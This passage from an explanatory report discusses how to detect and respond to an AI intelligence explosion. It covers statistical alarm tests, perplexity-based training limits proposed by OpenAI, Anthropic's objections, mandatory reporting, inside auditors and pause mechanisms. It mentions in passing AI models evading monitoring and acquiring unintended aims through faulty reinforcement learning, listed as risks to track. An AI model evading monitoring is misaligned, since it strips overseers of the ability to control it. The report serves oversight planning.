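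The observer knows the starting rate and the value of ℓ, but not whether progress is steady or accelerating. After a set number of improvements, the observer must decide which it is, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

A single wait is weak evidence because waits vary so much. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that rise. Adding up the squares over n improvements gives

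ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

The observer can decide once this total reaches a fixed amount, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and n to ℓ^(−2/3). Li and colleagues prove that n is about 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3) for a 5% error rate and a small ℓ.

The returns to research here are the same as in the worked example with a singularity after 19 months. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives about 129 improvements, compared with the exact answer of 130.

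| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

An observer needs more observations when improvements are small, but can decide sooner because small improvements arrive much more often. If each improvement is 1%, progress is only about 1.7 times its starting pace when the observer decides, compared with 11 times if each improvement is a doubling. The threshold in Anthropic's policy, twice the earlier pace, lies between the two.

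### A date that stays uncertain

Even someone who was sure of the acceleration and knew every number in the model could not predict the date exactly. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. At the start, when a doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the forecast is 19 months, with a range of about 10 to 32. Once a doubling takes one month, the forecast is 4.2 months, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1. The range narrows as doublings speed up, but its upper end is always 3.3 times its lower end.

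Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. For a response that takes twelve months to prepare to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, preparation must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the worked case, the expected doubling time is down to 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, so a twelve-month response would have to start earlier. A response started that day could take up to 9.7 months, while one started after the observer had seen nine doublings could take no more than 26 days.

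The returns ratio r is also uncertain. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the published interval for computer vision, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 produce enormous delays, so an average date would be a misleading basis for planning.

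### What a real observer lacks

Li and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their model leaves out limits on compute and data, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement is. Their observer also knows the starting rate and ℓ, which real observers do not. Without the starting rate, they think the test would need about 1.6 times as many observations, though they have not proved it. With 1% improvements, the decision would then come at about nine months, with seven and a half months left. Without ℓ, no fixed number of observations is enough, because an acceleration can always be too slight to detect. The designer of a real test therefore has to decide in advance the smallest acceleration it should catch.

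Even counting improvements is difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could have arrived at 722, 719 or 372, depending on the definition.

The ideal observer also starts watching when acceleration would begin, whereas real observers have to find a change at an unknown date. Epoch AI used scores through November 2025 to show that progress had sped up in April 2024, 19 months earlier. Some apparent changes may also come only from a benchmark's scale, which *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes as distorting.

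### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a test detects 80% of coming jumps and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no jump is coming. If it is used in 1,000 situations, 50 of which lead to a jump, it detects 40 of those 50 and gives 95 false alarms in the other 950, so only about 30% of its alarms are right. If 300 of the situations lead to a jump instead, it gives 240 true alarms and 70 false ones, so about 77% are right.

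The test is equally good in both cases, but the probability before the alarm is 5% in the first and 30% in the second. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of a jump by eight, whatever they were before. Someone who starts from the historical rate of large jumps, about 0.1% a year for a given measure, should still give a jump less than a 1% chance after the alarm. Someone who starts at one in three, as Christiano now does for superintelligence within a year, should go to 80%. A single alarm is therefore unlikely to end the disagreement between two such people.

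If the test finds nothing, an estimated 5% probability of a jump should fall to about 1%, and an estimated 30% probability to about 9%. Someone who was worried beforehand would still have reason to prepare.

The 80% and 10% rates are only an example. Nobody has measured them for AI, because there are no past intelligence explosions to test on. Lake plankton records are a discouraging precedent, since the detector that caught nearly all the tipping points also gave false alarms in most of the other records.

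### Testing every month

If a test runs monthly with a 10% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A real acceleration would almost certainly set it off too, so an alarm at some point during the year should raise a 5% probability of acceleration only to about 7%. Li and colleagues warn that their 5% error rate does not apply to someone who tests again after every improvement.

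A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real acceleration. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% for the whole year, each monthly test must have a false-alarm rate below 0.9%. If the test's readings follow a bell curve, its monthly chance of detecting a real acceleration then falls from 80% to about 40%. The stricter test would need three months to reach roughly the detection rate that the looser test reaches in one. That two-month delay matters little if ten months remain, but it is too long if only 1.7 months remain.

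Watching many measures at once causes the same problem. If 20 independent benchmarks each have a 10% false-alarm rate, there is an 88% chance that at least one gives a false alarm. If people then discuss only that benchmark, its alarm will look like much stronger evidence than it is.

### Requiring several indicators to agree

One solution is to choose a small set of indicators in advance and sound the alarm only when enough of them signal a jump. The next table assumes that each indicator has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent.

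| Rule for sounding the alarm | Jumps detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right, starting from 5% | Alarms that are right, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 30% | 77% |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 21% | 68% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 77% | 96% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% | 63% | 93% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single indicator in every column. But AI indicators probably don't err independently. When companies began training models to reason, scores on mathematics and coding tests rose together, and so did time horizons. If two indicators must agree, and half of each one's false alarms come from a cause that triggers both, the share of correct alarms falls from 77% to 39%, given a 5% starting probability of a jump. Three benchmarks are therefore a poor choice of indicators. A benchmark, a company's records of algorithmic progress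 and a controlled trial of its staff would probably share fewer errors.

### A trigger based on perplexity

A simpler design sounds the alarm when one measure crosses a fixed level. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended perplexity for this purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, so a lower perplexity is better.

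Pachocki reasons that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, no matter how much of the research AI does. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks companies may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One milestone towards that might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

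The proposal has the form of a hidden-threshold forecast because it names a quantity and an approximate critical value in advance. But the window for new abilities is not the proposed limit. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave neither a level nor a starting date for the first limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew.

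OpenAI also published its own log-perplexities for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This acceleration could itself be an alarm, but the estimate depends on part of a series of only 13 models, and larger training runs would lower the loss even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

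Any fixed trigger level gives the least warning when progress is fastest. Going from 0.80 to the top of Pachocki's window would take about four and a half years at the old pace, but less than eight months at the new one. To leave a year for a response, the alarm would have to sound at about 0.72 at the old pace and 0.86 at the new one. OpenAI's newest models have already passed 0.86. It would be better to sound the alarm when the predicted time left falls below the time needed to respond.

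### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

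Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

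Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores did, with an interval of 35 to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since a limit would encourage companies to improve their models in other ways.

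Davidmanheim raises a more technical objection. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. The one that divides the passage into 1,500 tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, while the one that divides it into 2,000 has a loss of 0.60 and seems to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this if every company also used the same text. OpenAI measured its figures on its own code, which other companies can't use to test their models.

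Kaplan's point about gaming applies more to a limit than to an alarm that only informs people, because a company has much more reason to distort a number that can halt its training runs. The point about reinforcement learning applies to both, because an observer who watched only the loss would have missed the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Kaplan would therefore track perplexity as one of several indicators, along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to watch the share of development work that AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

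### Required reports

All of these designs depend on information that companies hold. Before the dispute over perplexity, Chan and colleagues had called on governments to consider requiring standard reports. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so people at the two companies had already agreed that outsiders need more data.

Chan and colleagues want the reports to answer three questions:

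- How likely is an intelligence explosion? Companies would report what slows their research down and how they divide spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers.
- Has one begun? They would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency.
- Are people still in control? They would report how they oversee AI that does important research, how they decide to use it more widely, and any incidents.

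Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only for their own research or don't name the indicators to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but their coverage is incomplete and uneven.

A quarterly report could also come too late if only 1.7 months remain after the evidence becomes clear, because it describes events up to three months old. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outside auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power stations. These auditors could see a change within days and check for gaming, and governments could require them to evaluate new systems before companies use them internally.

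More data would not settle what counts as the start of an explosion. Chan and colleagues admit that a precise definition is difficult and leave it to later research. Unless a government chooses a definition before it collects the figures, companies and officials can argue about it while the time to respond runs out.

### Acting on weak evidence

How reliable an alarm must be depends on what people will do in response. If a measure's downsides are a tenth as large as the harm it would prevent in a jump, it is worth taking once the chance of a jump exceeds 10%. An alarm that raises the probability from 5% to 30% would therefore justify many precautions with small downsides, though not a permanent ban. Early action should be easy to reverse, since 70% of such alarms would be false.

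For instance, a company could move half of its AI researchers from improving AI to safety work. Under the returns in Li and colleagues' model, this multiplies the time left by 2^1.40, or about 2.6. If ten months remain, the company gains about 16 months, but if only 1.7 remain, it gains less than three. These gains depend on the exponent of 1.40, which is doubtful. With an exponent of 1, the time left would only double. If the alarm proves false, the company can move the researchers back.

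Moving a constant share of researchers only delays the singularity. To get exponential growth instead, the company would have to move about 47% of its AI researchers by the time capability had grown tenfold and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Li and colleagues show that even then, oversight could fall behind if safety research had poor enough returns.

Governments need to prepare such measures beforehand, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Chan and colleagues suggest ways to pause particular research tasks in data centres, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and emergency plans that officials could activate as evidence appeared. They warn that some legal and institutional safeguards take years to establish, and that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

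### An alarm for each account

If the steepening account is right, repeated measurements should show each doubling taking less time than the last, so it makes sense to track several indicators. At least two of three fairly independent measures should agree before anyone takes costly action. Cheap preparations should start sooner, because clear statistical proof may come only when progress is already many times faster than before.

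Under the hidden-threshold account, forecasters should track the quantity that drives the jump, even if the headline measures look ordinary. The alarm should sound when that quantity, at its current pace, would reach the critical value before people could respond. If the critical value is uncertain, it is safer to assume a low one, as Fermi happened to do in his early forecasts. Required reporting matters most here because the quantities most likely to drive a jump, such as AI's contribution to research, are visible only inside companies.

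If the rate of progress switches without warning, no test can detect the switch before it happens. Auditors could notice it sooner by taking readings every week or even every day, but they would need strict limits on false alarms. The response would have to be prepared in advance, with someone authorised to pause research at once and resume it if the reading proved wrong. Spending on this preparation would have to be based on the estimated odds of a switch and the damage it could do.
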